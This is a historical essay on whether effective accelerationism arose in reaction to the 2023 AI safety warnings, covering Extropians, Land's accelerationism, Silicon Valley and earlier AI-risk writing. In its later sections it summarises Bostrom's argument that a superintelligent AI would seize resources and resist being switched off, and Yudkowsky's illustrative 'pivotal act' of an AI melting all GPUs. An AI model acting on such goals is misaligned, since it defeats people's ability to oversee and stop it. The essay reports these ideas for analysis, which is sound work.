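# Whether effective accelerationism reacted to AI safety alarm or predated it

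## The question and the dates it turns on

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a loosely organised movement whose members want technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, to advance as fast as possible. It took shape on Twitter among a few pseudonymous users. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, traces the earliest known uses of the name to 31 May and 1 June 2022. By the end of 2023 its supporters included well-known investors, and it had a reputation as the chief adversary of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing large-scale harm.

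The e/acc movement had its name almost ten months before the best-known AI warning of spring 2023, a March open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. These dates fit badly with the account journalists and critics often give, in which e/acc was a reaction to talk of AI doom. In that account, researchers and executives spent the spring of 2023 warning that AI might kill everyone, and engineers and investors who did not want anyone to slow them down responded with e/acc.

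The mismatch appears even within single articles. In *The Automation Race*, a December 2023 newspaper column, Roose counted e/acc among the groups that had come out of "the AI boom of the past year", but later dated its formation to 2022. In *Tech Strikes Back*, an early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova put the launch in May 2022 but explained the movement as a response to technologists' new fear of their own work. Her main examples of that fear were two public warnings from 2023. Both writers could be right, since a group can start for one reason and become big enough to notice for another, and "reaction" can describe either.

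### E/acc, AI safety and effective altruism

Accelerationists mostly share a set of things they oppose. They are against regulating AI, and many of them would rather developers published their software openly than a few large companies controlled it. They call people who want to slow technology "decels" and people who expect an AI catastrophe "doomers". They agree less about other things. For *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds spoke to Nick Davidov, an investor for whom e/acc means only that further progress will pay for repairing the damage that progress does. Dodds also spoke to Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who believes that people who build AI are carrying out the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Pandey is closer to the founders, who make their case in terms of physics and evolution.

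The founders have also denied opposing all safety work. One founder, known as Bayeslord, described alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as valuable "reliability engineering" in a post that The New Atlantis reprinted. Bayeslord objected to the "apocalyptoids" and to letting fear guide how fast people should build.

AI safety is less unified than its opponents tend to suggest. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety described its mission as reducing societal-scale risk from AI through research, advocacy and field-building. The people most worried about extinction mainly fear that somebody will build a very capable system whose goals differ from ours and which nobody can control. They disagree about the remedy. Some run AI companies, and others want to shut down those companies' largest projects.

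The argument about AI also includes critics who are neither accelerationists nor safety advocates. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes researchers concerned with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Some of these researchers attacked the 2023 open letter because they thought it focused on speculative risks at the expense of present ones. They wanted more restraint on AI companies, so counting every hostile response to the letter as accelerationist overstates the accelerationist backlash.

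Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It began with a data-driven approach to charitable giving, and part of it came to prioritize the risk that AI might destroy humanity. That part overlaps heavily with AI safety, though many people belong to only one of the two.

The name "effective accelerationism" replaces "altruism" in "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", an older term for a family of theories that capitalism and technology should speed up, for ends that differ from author to author. Asparouhova called the new name a jab at EA, and Dodds called it a pun. Business Insider called it a "riff" and added that e/acc "took off in 2023, though its exact origins remain unclear", in a passage that the linguistics blog Language Log reprinted in *Effective X*.

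The joke only works on people who have heard of EA, so whoever coined the name had EA in mind by the end of May 2022. That is real but limited evidence about origins, because the coiners may have been sick of EA's warnings about AI or its moral tone, or may just have seen a familiar phrase that was easy to parody. Even people who agree that e/acc is a reaction disagree about what it is reacting to. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that he saw it as a response to the "moral judgemental-ness" of effective altruists. Lonsdale, a sympathetic investor, introduced it in *Ep 76* of a podcast as a "cultural counterforce" to doomers and to degrowth, the view that rich economies should stop expanding for the sake of the environment and society.

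### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six months after the first uses of the name e/acc. The launch led to the public alarm of 2023 by giving warnings about AI an audience. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview and listed its faults, including plausible but wrong answers, excessive wordiness and occasional compliance with harmful requests. The announcement did not mention human extinction. OpenAI's staff did not expect many users. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and ChatGPT had a million within five days. The launch, rather than the alarm, could also explain almost anything that happened to e/acc afterwards.

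Next came the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, dated 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. If the labs did not do so quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. The letter does not use the word "extinction", and it states that it is not calling for a halt to AI development in general.

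Most readers first saw this pause letter a week after its official date. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that it had appeared the day before and that more than 1,200 people had signed. The Future of Life Institute had circulated the text under embargo. Its staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that copies had reached social media too early and that some people had added false signatures before the institute was ready to publish widely. This probably explains the delay. The week doesn't affect the question of who came first, because both dates fall just under ten months after e/acc was named. It matters more for detecting a jump in the movement's following, which should be measured from 29 March.

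Also on 29 March, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been arguing about the dangers of AI for about twenty years. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. If anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, and said governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing a data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, and two days later he added a note saying it was not.

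The Center for AI Safety released its own one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, one day less than a year after the earliest known use of "e/acc". The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 of them. They included the heads of three leading AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) and two of the world's most cited computer scientists (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio).

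The texts often grouped together as "the alarm" differ in how severe a danger they described and how much they demanded. The pause letter described the danger fairly guardedly but made a long list of demands. The extinction statement warned that AI could cause extinction but demanded no particular policy. Yudkowsky was extreme in both his prediction and his demands. An engineer might shrug at a prediction of extinction and still fight a law that stopped a project, so anyone who argues that the alarm provoked accelerationists should say whether the predictions or the proposals provoked them.

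### Origin, growth and organisation

Whether AI alarm caused e/acc is three questions, which can have different answers. The first, about origin, is whether the movement would have existed without the alarm. The second, about growth, is whether the alarm brought followers, attention and famous supporters to a movement that already existed. The third, about organisation, is whether the alarm turned a scattered online following into a political movement with money, staff, and laws to support or defeat.

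A date can settle part of the first question. If e/acc existed in the middle of 2022, warnings published in the spring of 2023 did not create it. This assumes that the group that took the name in 2022 is the same movement people were arguing about a year later. Somebody could object that the 2022 version was just a few accounts making jokes, and that the movement worth discussing dates from 2023. That objection may have some merit, but it is clearer to argue it as a claim about the movement's growth.

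The founding date of effective accelerationism has no bearing on what made it grow. A tenants' union founded in 2010 may owe nearly all its members to a rent rise in 2015. Backlash here means opposition that would have been absent or weaker without a particular campaign. The founding date helps establish whether the opposition would have been absent without the campaign, but not whether it would have been weaker.

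Rapid growth in e/acc after March 2023 would fit a backlash against the safety warnings, but ChatGPT could also have made millions of people care about AI and sent some of them into each camp. The warnings and the movement's growth would then share a cause, and neither need have produced the other. Asparouhova pointed instead to the techlash, the public and political turn against large technology companies from about 2016. Many of the technologists who took up e/acc did not work on AI, and she thought that disputes over AI safety could not explain its appeal to them. Telling these explanations apart takes more detailed evidence than the order of events, such as when particular people joined and what reasons they gave.

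Organisation raises the same difficulty and a further one, because alarm could produce organised opposition without winning e/acc any new believers. If warnings lead legislators to draft bills, companies and investors have a reason to pay for lobbying, whether or not they share e/acc's beliefs. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2024 for a version of the claim that safety advocates had helped to organise their own opponents. Pointing to a tweet from May 2022 does not answer a claim about how opposition became organised.

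### Which alarm?

So far "the alarm" has meant the public warnings that began in early 2023 and reached governments and the general press that spring. This section calls those the 2023 alarm, and warnings from before ChatGPT's release the earlier alarm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the risks of AI catastrophe in 2005. A blog he started the following year with the economist Robin Hanson led to LessWrong, an online forum where people worried about AI gathered. The pause letter cites several older works, including *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The earlier warnings reached mostly specialists and people on internet forums, and Asparouhova described the field in those years as a cottage industry that rich technologists supported much as financiers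 support the arts.

E/acc could therefore be older than the 2023 alarm and still be a reaction to the earlier one. In July 2022, more than four months before ChatGPT's release, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) already offered counter-arguments to "AGI alarmists". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly any task.) This proves that the founders knew of the earlier alarm and disliked it, but not that they would have stayed quiet without it, since a new movement may pick up opponents along with its other ideas.

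The two alarms also lead to different practical lessons. The 2023 warnings came from people who chose to address the whole public. If those warnings created an opposition, then going public had a drawback that the next group to consider an open letter should weigh. The earlier alarm was years of papers, books and blog posts by many people, and avoiding its effects would have meant hardly discussing the subject at all. The 2022 date helps defend the pause letter against the charge that it created e/acc. It doesn't defend people who had been writing about AI catastrophe since 2005, but anyone who brings the charge against them needs evidence of what the founders had been reading, and what had annoyed them, before June 2022.

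## Pro-technology and accelerationist ideas before 2022

Long before anyone wrote "e/acc", several groups had argued for faster technological progress and against the people who wanted to restrain it. The most likely ancestors of e/acc are the Extropians of the 1990s, the philosophers known as accelerationists, Silicon Valley libertarians, and economists and investors who thought that progress had stalled. None of these groups began as a response to warnings about AI. If e/acc got its main ideas from them, those ideas did not come from the warnings, though the warnings may still have given somebody a reason to combine them in 2022. But people often arrive at similar ideas separately, so a resemblance is much weaker evidence of influence than a quotation or a personal tie.

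### The Extropians and the young Yudkowsky

The Extropians were a small group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Max More, a philosopher, started the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996) defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality, opportunity, growth and other good things, and gave five principles for increasing it. Four concerned personal and technological ambition: boundless expansion, self-transformation, "dynamic optimism" and the intelligent use of technology. Extropians hoped to live indefinitely, merge with machines and settle the universe.

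The fifth principle, spontaneous order, was about politics. More believed that the best kinds of order arise without a planner, as in evolution, ecosystems and markets. He thought prices carry more information than any group of experts could collect, so he rejected central control of the economy and was sceptical of political solutions generally. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that research on complex systems pointed to the need for "a system without people in the middle".

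More's main opponents were environmentalists. He accused proponents of "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and trying to strangle human evolution. Accelerationists now say similar things about AI doomers. But AI was only one of the many promising technologies he listed, and he favoured "careful and cautious development" of powerful ones, as long as caution did not stop progress.

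In 2004 More turned this outlook into a rule for regulators. He wanted it to replace the precautionary principle, which holds that authorities may restrict an activity that could harm health or the environment before scientists have established that it does. The Rio Declaration of 1992 limited that principle to threats of serious or irreversible damage and called for cost-effective measures. The later Wingspread Declaration extended it to any threat of harm and put the burden of proof on those proposing the activity.

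In *The Proactionary Principle*, More objected that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst result of acting and assume that not acting is safe. They overlook natural dangers, such as infection and famine, and the harm that restrictions can do. Richer countries tend to have healthier citizens, so a rule that slows economic growth may cost lives even if it prevents some accidents. More argued that if earlier generations had followed such a rule, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

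His alternative put the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions. Regulators should count the benefits lost by abandoning a technology, treat natural and man-made risks alike, and restrict an activity only if the possible harm is reasonably probable and severe, and then only in proportion to that harm. A revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), added that regulators should set a date to reconsider each decision.

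More's examples were pesticides, genetically modified crops and medical biotechnology, and it isn't obvious what his principle would recommend about AI. He ranked known threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, which is a reason not to restrict a technology because of machines that nobody has built yet. But he also ranked irreversible effects above temporary ones, and extinction is irreversible. The principle is still good evidence that organised hostility to technological caution existed before AI became its subject.

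In November 1996 Yudkowsky, a seventeen-year-old Extropian who eventually took the side of caution, told the Extropians' email list about his new web page, "Staring Into The Singularity" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). The singularity is the point at which intelligence greater than ours makes the future impossible to foresee, and the page offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later recalled, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, that one sentence by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had shown him how he would spend his life.

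Much of Yudkowsky's next plan would have suited e/acc. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people and repeatedly redesign itself until it surpassed them. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, and a commercial industry would grow up around it. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wrote, supporters should oppose the rules "or evade those regulations if they are successful", and he considered moving the project to Australia or China.

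Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI partly because he feared nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule. He thought it was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist before anyone could fight a war using nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had grown up suspecting that anyone who mentioned a technology's risks was after easy applause or secretly hoped to regulate it out of existence. In 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, he noticed for the first time that the survival of all intelligent life on Earth might be at stake. He kept his plan to build AI at full speed but changed his reason for it.

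The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in July 2000 with the mission "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The word "Friendly" suggests that Yudkowsky already worried about what such a machine might do. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that it was late 2002 when he looked back at his 1997 designs and understood his mistake. Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of AI alarm, therefore spent his early years among people who wanted to speed up technology, and for a time he was more impatient for AI than most of them.

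### Accelerationism from Land to the "/acc" factions

The word "accelerationism" comes from a different intellectual setting. Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he became the leading figure in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of staff and students who mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and electronic dance music. In spring 1994 he gave a talk called "Meltdown" at a conference on campus. Most of the audience had been at a rave the night before, according to *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

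Land's *Meltdown* tells a story in which "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". Commerce and technology accelerate each other until social order crumbles, markets "learn to manufacture intelligence", and politicians try to control what is happening.

Twenty-three years later, Land (2017) explained the mechanism more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, starting with the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room near one temperature, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. Land thought capitalism worked by positive feedback because commerce and industry stimulate each other, and each round strengthens the next. In his account, as the loop intensifies it runs more and more by itself, for no purpose except its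 own growth, and humanity is "its temporary host, not its master". In effect, Land treated capitalism as an intelligence that improves itself, with AI as one of its products.

Land took the idea of speeding this up from *Anti-Oedipus*, a 1972 book by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They asked whether the revolutionary path might be to go further with the market instead of withdrawing from it. They used "deterritorialization" to mean the way a process like capitalism breaks up settled arrangements, and Land wrote that accelerationists had never really talked about anything else.

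Benjamin Noys, a critic of Land's position, coined the term "accelerationism" around 2010. According to the *U/Acc Primer*, a reading guide from the late 2010s, some of the people Noys was criticising then adopted the word, apparently at the prompting of Mark Fisher, a former member of the CCRU. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing version, the "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They wanted to take over the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built and use them to reach a society beyond capitalism. Land argued that this was impossible, because anything that reliably accelerated society would turn out to be capital.

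The philosopher Pete Wolfendale, whom the *U/Acc Primer* quotes at length, denied that any contributor to the standard anthology, *#Accelerate* (2014), had ever wanted to make capitalism worse until it collapsed. Many outsiders believe that this is what accelerationists want. Land certainly didn't, since he likes capitalism and does not expect its contradictions to destroy it. Some far-right terrorists also call themselves accelerationists, and they do want to cause a social breakdown. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, treated them and e/acc as two separate ways the word has survived.

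By 2017 the argument had moved largely to blogs and Twitter, where factions identified themselves by a letter or two, a slash and "acc". L/acc was the left version and R/acc the right. U/acc, or unconditional accelerationism, tried to study the process itself without deciding whom it should benefit. There were also G/acc, Z/acc and Bl/acc. *Notes on Blacceleration* (Dean, 2017) explored Bl/acc. The participants were mostly interested in philosophy and the fate of capitalism. They usually argued with one another, and they had no programme for AI companies.

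### Silicon Valley from the 1990s to the techlash

By the mid-1990s, many people who built technology had come to distrust governments. The best-known description of this outlook is "The Californian Ideology", a 1995 essay by the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. They argued that Silicon Valley had combined the hippies' dislike of authority with a belief in free markets, and that faith in technology held the two together. Believers expected computer networks to free individuals and make the state largely irrelevant. Barbrook and Cameron objected that the state had paid for much of the technology, including the early internet, and that the promised freedom would go mainly to people who were already well off.

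The essay was an attack on the people it described, and they did not use it as a creed, so e/acc is unlikely to have drawn on it directly. It is better evidence of how common such views were. Technologists had also fought governments over particular rules. Asparouhova writes in The New Atlantis that the United States once treated cryptographic code as a munition and restricted its export, and that technologists campaigned for the right to share it across borders. Open-source programmers of the period likewise insisted that nobody should limit how others used their code. Accelerationists later made a similar argument when they defended the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

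A different complaint, that there had been too little progress, became popular among technologists in the 2010s. The economist Tyler Cowen warned in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the American economy had begun to plateau. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, partly blamed the technology industry itself. In *Zero to One* (2014) he distinguished "definite" optimists, who work towards a particular future, from "indefinite" optimists, who expect the future to be better without knowing how. He thought Silicon Valley had too many indefinite optimists, and that its founders copied one another's methods and made small improvements to software instead of designing something new.

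In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a "new science of progress" to study why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. This led to a movement called progress studies, which looked for the institutional obstacles to clean energy, housing and scientific research. In April 2020 the investor Marc Andreessen made the same complaint more angrily in "It's Time to Build". He thought Western countries had run short of masks, tests and ventilators during the pandemic because of a general unwillingness to build things, which also explained expensive housing and poor transport. These writers blamed complacency, bad regulation and entrenched interests, and hardly mentioned people who feared AI.

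The techlash gave technologists a more personal grievance. Until 2016 the public had mostly admired them. After Donald Trump's election that year, legislators blamed technology companies for helping him win, and criticism of the industry that had already been building became much harder to ignore. Asparouhova described founders and engineers who had lost their sense of identity and went looking for a new one. Some accepted the criticism and went to work on misinformation or biased algorithms. Others took up progress studies, or organised to change how San Francisco was run. Still others read Land and the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who wanted to replace liberal democracy with monarchy. Land therefore had readers in the technology industry several years before e/acc existed.

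### Inheritance and resemblance

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to both e/acc and its opponents, classed e/acc as a variant of TESCREAL and called its quarrel with effective altruism a family dispute. Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had earlier used that acronym to group seven outlooks: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that a singularity is coming and that people should bring it about), cosmism (the hope of spreading through and redesigning the universe), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great weight to the interests of people who may live in the far future).

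Torres had good evidence that the two camps want similar things. Both hope that intelligent life will spread through space and use far more energy than it does today, and both are willing to see it take a non-biological form. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except building human-level AI. Yudkowsky's early writing makes the two camps look even more alike. Torres thought their differences over AI risk and regulation were small compared with this shared vision, but those differences affect what each camp wants done now, so they would matter most to a legislator voting on a bill.

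There is also very little evidence that some of e/acc's supposed ancestors influenced it. The clearest influence is accelerationism. E/acc's founders took the word and kept the slash that the Twitter factions had used. Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, acknowledged both accelerationism and cosmism when he wrote that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism to the basic accelerationist framework". The founders also wrote of a "technocapital singularity". Torres traced this phrase to the singularitarians, but Land had used exactly those words in 1994, so he is the more likely source. None of this proves that the founders had studied Land closely, since people can pick up popular terms without reading the books behind them. When e/acc appeared, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword".

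The evidence for a link to the Extropians is weaker. Verdon named his computing company Extropic, which Torres took as a sign of Extropian influence. Verdon must have known the word, but the company's name doesn't show where he got his views on regulation. Andreessen's later claim that slowing AI would cause deaths follows the same reasoning as More's Proactionary Principle, and Torres thought he was drawing on it. But Andreessen could have reached the idea independently, since anyone who believes that a technology saves lives will conclude that delaying it causes deaths. More's enthusiasm for self-organising systems also resembles Verdon's appeals to physics, and More put *Order Out of Chaos*, a book about thermodynamics by Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers, on the Extropians' reading list. Unless Verdon cited More or the list, this resemblance only suggests influence.

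Andreessen is the most obvious personal link to the stagnation writers, because he eventually put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. But he joined as a supporter, which doesn't show that he influenced the movement's founders. Verdon wrote that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth", but William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, also considered technological stagnation a grave threat, so both sides shared the worry. Verdon's own testimony supports a link to the techlash. He said in 2023 that engineers in large companies had learned to hate themselves, and that he had wanted an ideology in which they were the heroes. This is direct evidence about his motives, though it is weaker because he gave it after the movement had become well known.

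Some older accelerationists deny that e/acc belongs to their tradition. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism*, a late 2023 post on a philosophy blog whose author still identifies as an accelerationist, dismissed it as neoliberal optimism about markets under a new name. The blogger's accelerationism came from Fisher, who wanted to speed up only the changes that capitalism starts and then holds back, such as desires it creates and cannot satisfy, because these might lead people beyond capitalism. E/acc's supporters do not want to go beyond it. When a YouTuber connected e/acc with the older theories, Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, protested that he was a moderate Democrat who wanted human abundance. This delighted the blogger, who had long suspected that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism".

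The complaint is fair if Fisher, or Srnicek and Williams, represent the tradition, but less so if Land does, since he never wanted to escape capitalism either. Noys, who has no stake in defending the name, thought e/acc had borrowed ideas from Land and took it as a sign of how persistent right-wing accelerationism is. Even so, Land and most e/acc supporters expect very different futures for humans. Land wrote in 1994, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line d'Ancona quoted in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. Verdon is closer to Land than Tan is, since Verdon and a co-author professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence. Tan's hopes are closer to those of the Extropians, who told the Ottawa Citizen that they cared about the planet's future because they planned to be there.

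## AI safety alarm before June 2022

By the spring of 2022, when e/acc's founders chose their name, people who worked in technology could easily find warnings about AI. Some were more than ten years old, and the gloomiest had appeared within the past few months. Very few asked governments to stop or slow AI, so critics of this early alarm had far more predictions than proposals to object to.

### LessWrong and *Superintelligence*

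From about 2006 to 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly tried to build a community of people who might work on AI safety. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on clear thinking, which became the core of LessWrong, and began a Harry Potter fan fiction that taught similar lessons. In 2013 MIRI turned to mathematical research on how to build an AI that people could control.

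In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI later recommended as background reading. He argued that no single event would convince everyone that AGI was close, so researchers should not wait for one before working on safety. He was asking researchers for time and donors for money, and programmers who disagreed could ignore him without losing anything.

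Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took these worries to a much larger audience. He argued that a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still pursue a worthless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. It might therefore take control of the world without any malice. Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how to control such machines before anyone built one.

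Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Many AI researchers thought such fears were silly, and one of the best known, Andrew Ng, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Sam Altman had also recommended the book. He and Musk shared Bostrom's worries, and they responded by helping to found OpenAI at the end of 2015 to build AI themselves.

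The dispute did not produce a movement to speed up AI. This suggests that a famous warning isn't enough to create one, though AI could do much less in 2014 and there was less to argue about.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's next widely discussed warning, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was about technology in general. He had circulated a draft by 2018, and the journal *Global Policy* published the final version in November 2019. Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Bostrom thought only luck had kept us from drawing a black ball so far.

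To illustrate a black ball, he imagined that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In his scenario, a student could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could try to ban nuclear physics, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret, and nobody could confiscate all the glass. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city, that would have been more than 7,000 people in 2019.

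The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it is now:

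- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Easy nuclear weapons would be dangerous because of those few people, but Bostrom also described black balls that could cause damage without them. A new weapon might greatly favor whichever power attacked first. Billions of people might gain from small acts that together caused a catastrophe, like a much worse version of global warming. Or a technology might have a hidden danger that even careful and cooperative users missed.

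Bostrom thought that halting all technological development to make such a world safe was unrealistic, and would itself be a catastrophe because civilisation would stagnate permanently. He preferred to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this might only buy time. Changing people's motives would not help much if a handful of exceptions could still cause a disaster. He concluded that general protection would require "preventive policing" that could intercept anyone preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous conflicts between states.

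Bostrom illustrated the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI programs look for suspicious behaviour and alert a "freedom officer", who can talk to the wearer or send the police. The names suggest that he didn't expect readers to find the idea attractive. He calculated that covering the whole world at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1% of global output. He doubted that governments could wait for a black ball before building the system, since they might then have only days or hours to react.

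Bostrom's support for these measures was qualified. He called it an open question whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He warned that surveillance could protect despots, that a bad world government might never allow an alternative, and that even an unused system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He offered "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and suggested starting with smaller steps such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. But he also wrote that his analysis gave people a reason to view much stronger surveillance and global governance more favourably, and that they should do so, so readers who objected to that had understood him correctly.

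AI plays only a small part in Bostrom's argument, which takes more of its examples from biotechnology. He included AI in a list of technologies that might tempt states to attack one another, and he mentioned a race to build superintelligence in an endnote. A libertarian engineer might have found the argument more threatening than a warning about AI alone, because almost any invention could become a reason for surveillance.

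### The MIRI conversations and "Death With Dignity"

At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that its research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In autumn 2021 MIRI's researchers held long chatroom debates with people from other AI safety groups, and the institute published the logs almost unedited. In a related transcript published that November, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". He thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising ideas for changing that.

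The example about destroying the world's AI chips comes from a debate that Ngo and Yudkowsky held on 5 September 2021 and that MIRI also published in November. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after its invention. Then too many people would have it, and one of them would destroy the world. He argued that one of the first groups therefore had to use its AI to prevent this, and he called such an intervention a "pivotal act". To show how powerful the act would have to be, he gave the example of building self-replicating nanosystems, or microscopic machines, to "melt all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train AI.

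He explained at once that this was only an illustration, so quoting it as his plan is a misreading. The machines would have to work in the open world, which would make them needlessly hard to align, so "we should do some other thing instead". If anyone was outraged, he could answer, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." He wrote that the act he actually had in mind was also politically unacceptable, but he didn't say what it was.

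Other participants were less gloomy. Ngo hoped that AI systems would do much of the work on alignment before they became dangerous, and the researcher Paul Christiano expected AI's effects to grow gradually and predictably. None of this was a campaign for regulation. Yudkowsky predicted in the same series that governments would not prepare for AI competently, and he first asked them for a worldwide halt in 2023, in TIME.

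MIRI published the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), on 2 March. On 1 April Yudkowsky posted the essay "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard", and that people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He had already used this language in the discussion of AGI interventions.

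Yudkowsky defined dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of survival. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from a third to a half. The scale gave people who thought the cause almost hopeless a reason to keep working on it.

The essay appeared on April Fool's Day, so some readers wondered whether it was a joke. Yudkowsky was serious about everything except the title and a closing exchange about the date. Not all of his colleagues shared his despair. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers gave probabilities of catastrophe between 66% and 98%.

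Readers eventually left more than 500 comments, and many disliked the slogan. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* took its title from a card player's phrase for playing as if the card you need will come. It accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, but called Yudkowsky's framing "demotivating and depressing". People who rejected the argument could easily have disliked its mood more than these readers, who took it seriously.

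*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's long list of reasons for expecting disaster, appeared in early June 2022, just after the earliest known uses of "e/acc", so it came too late to have inspired the name. It repeats the chip example as "burn all GPUs", and Yudkowsky again denies advocating it. E/acc's founders could have read *AGI Ruin* before they published their principles in July, so the reply to "AGI alarmists" in those principles is weaker evidence of what the founders had in mind in May.

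### Bankman-Fried's money

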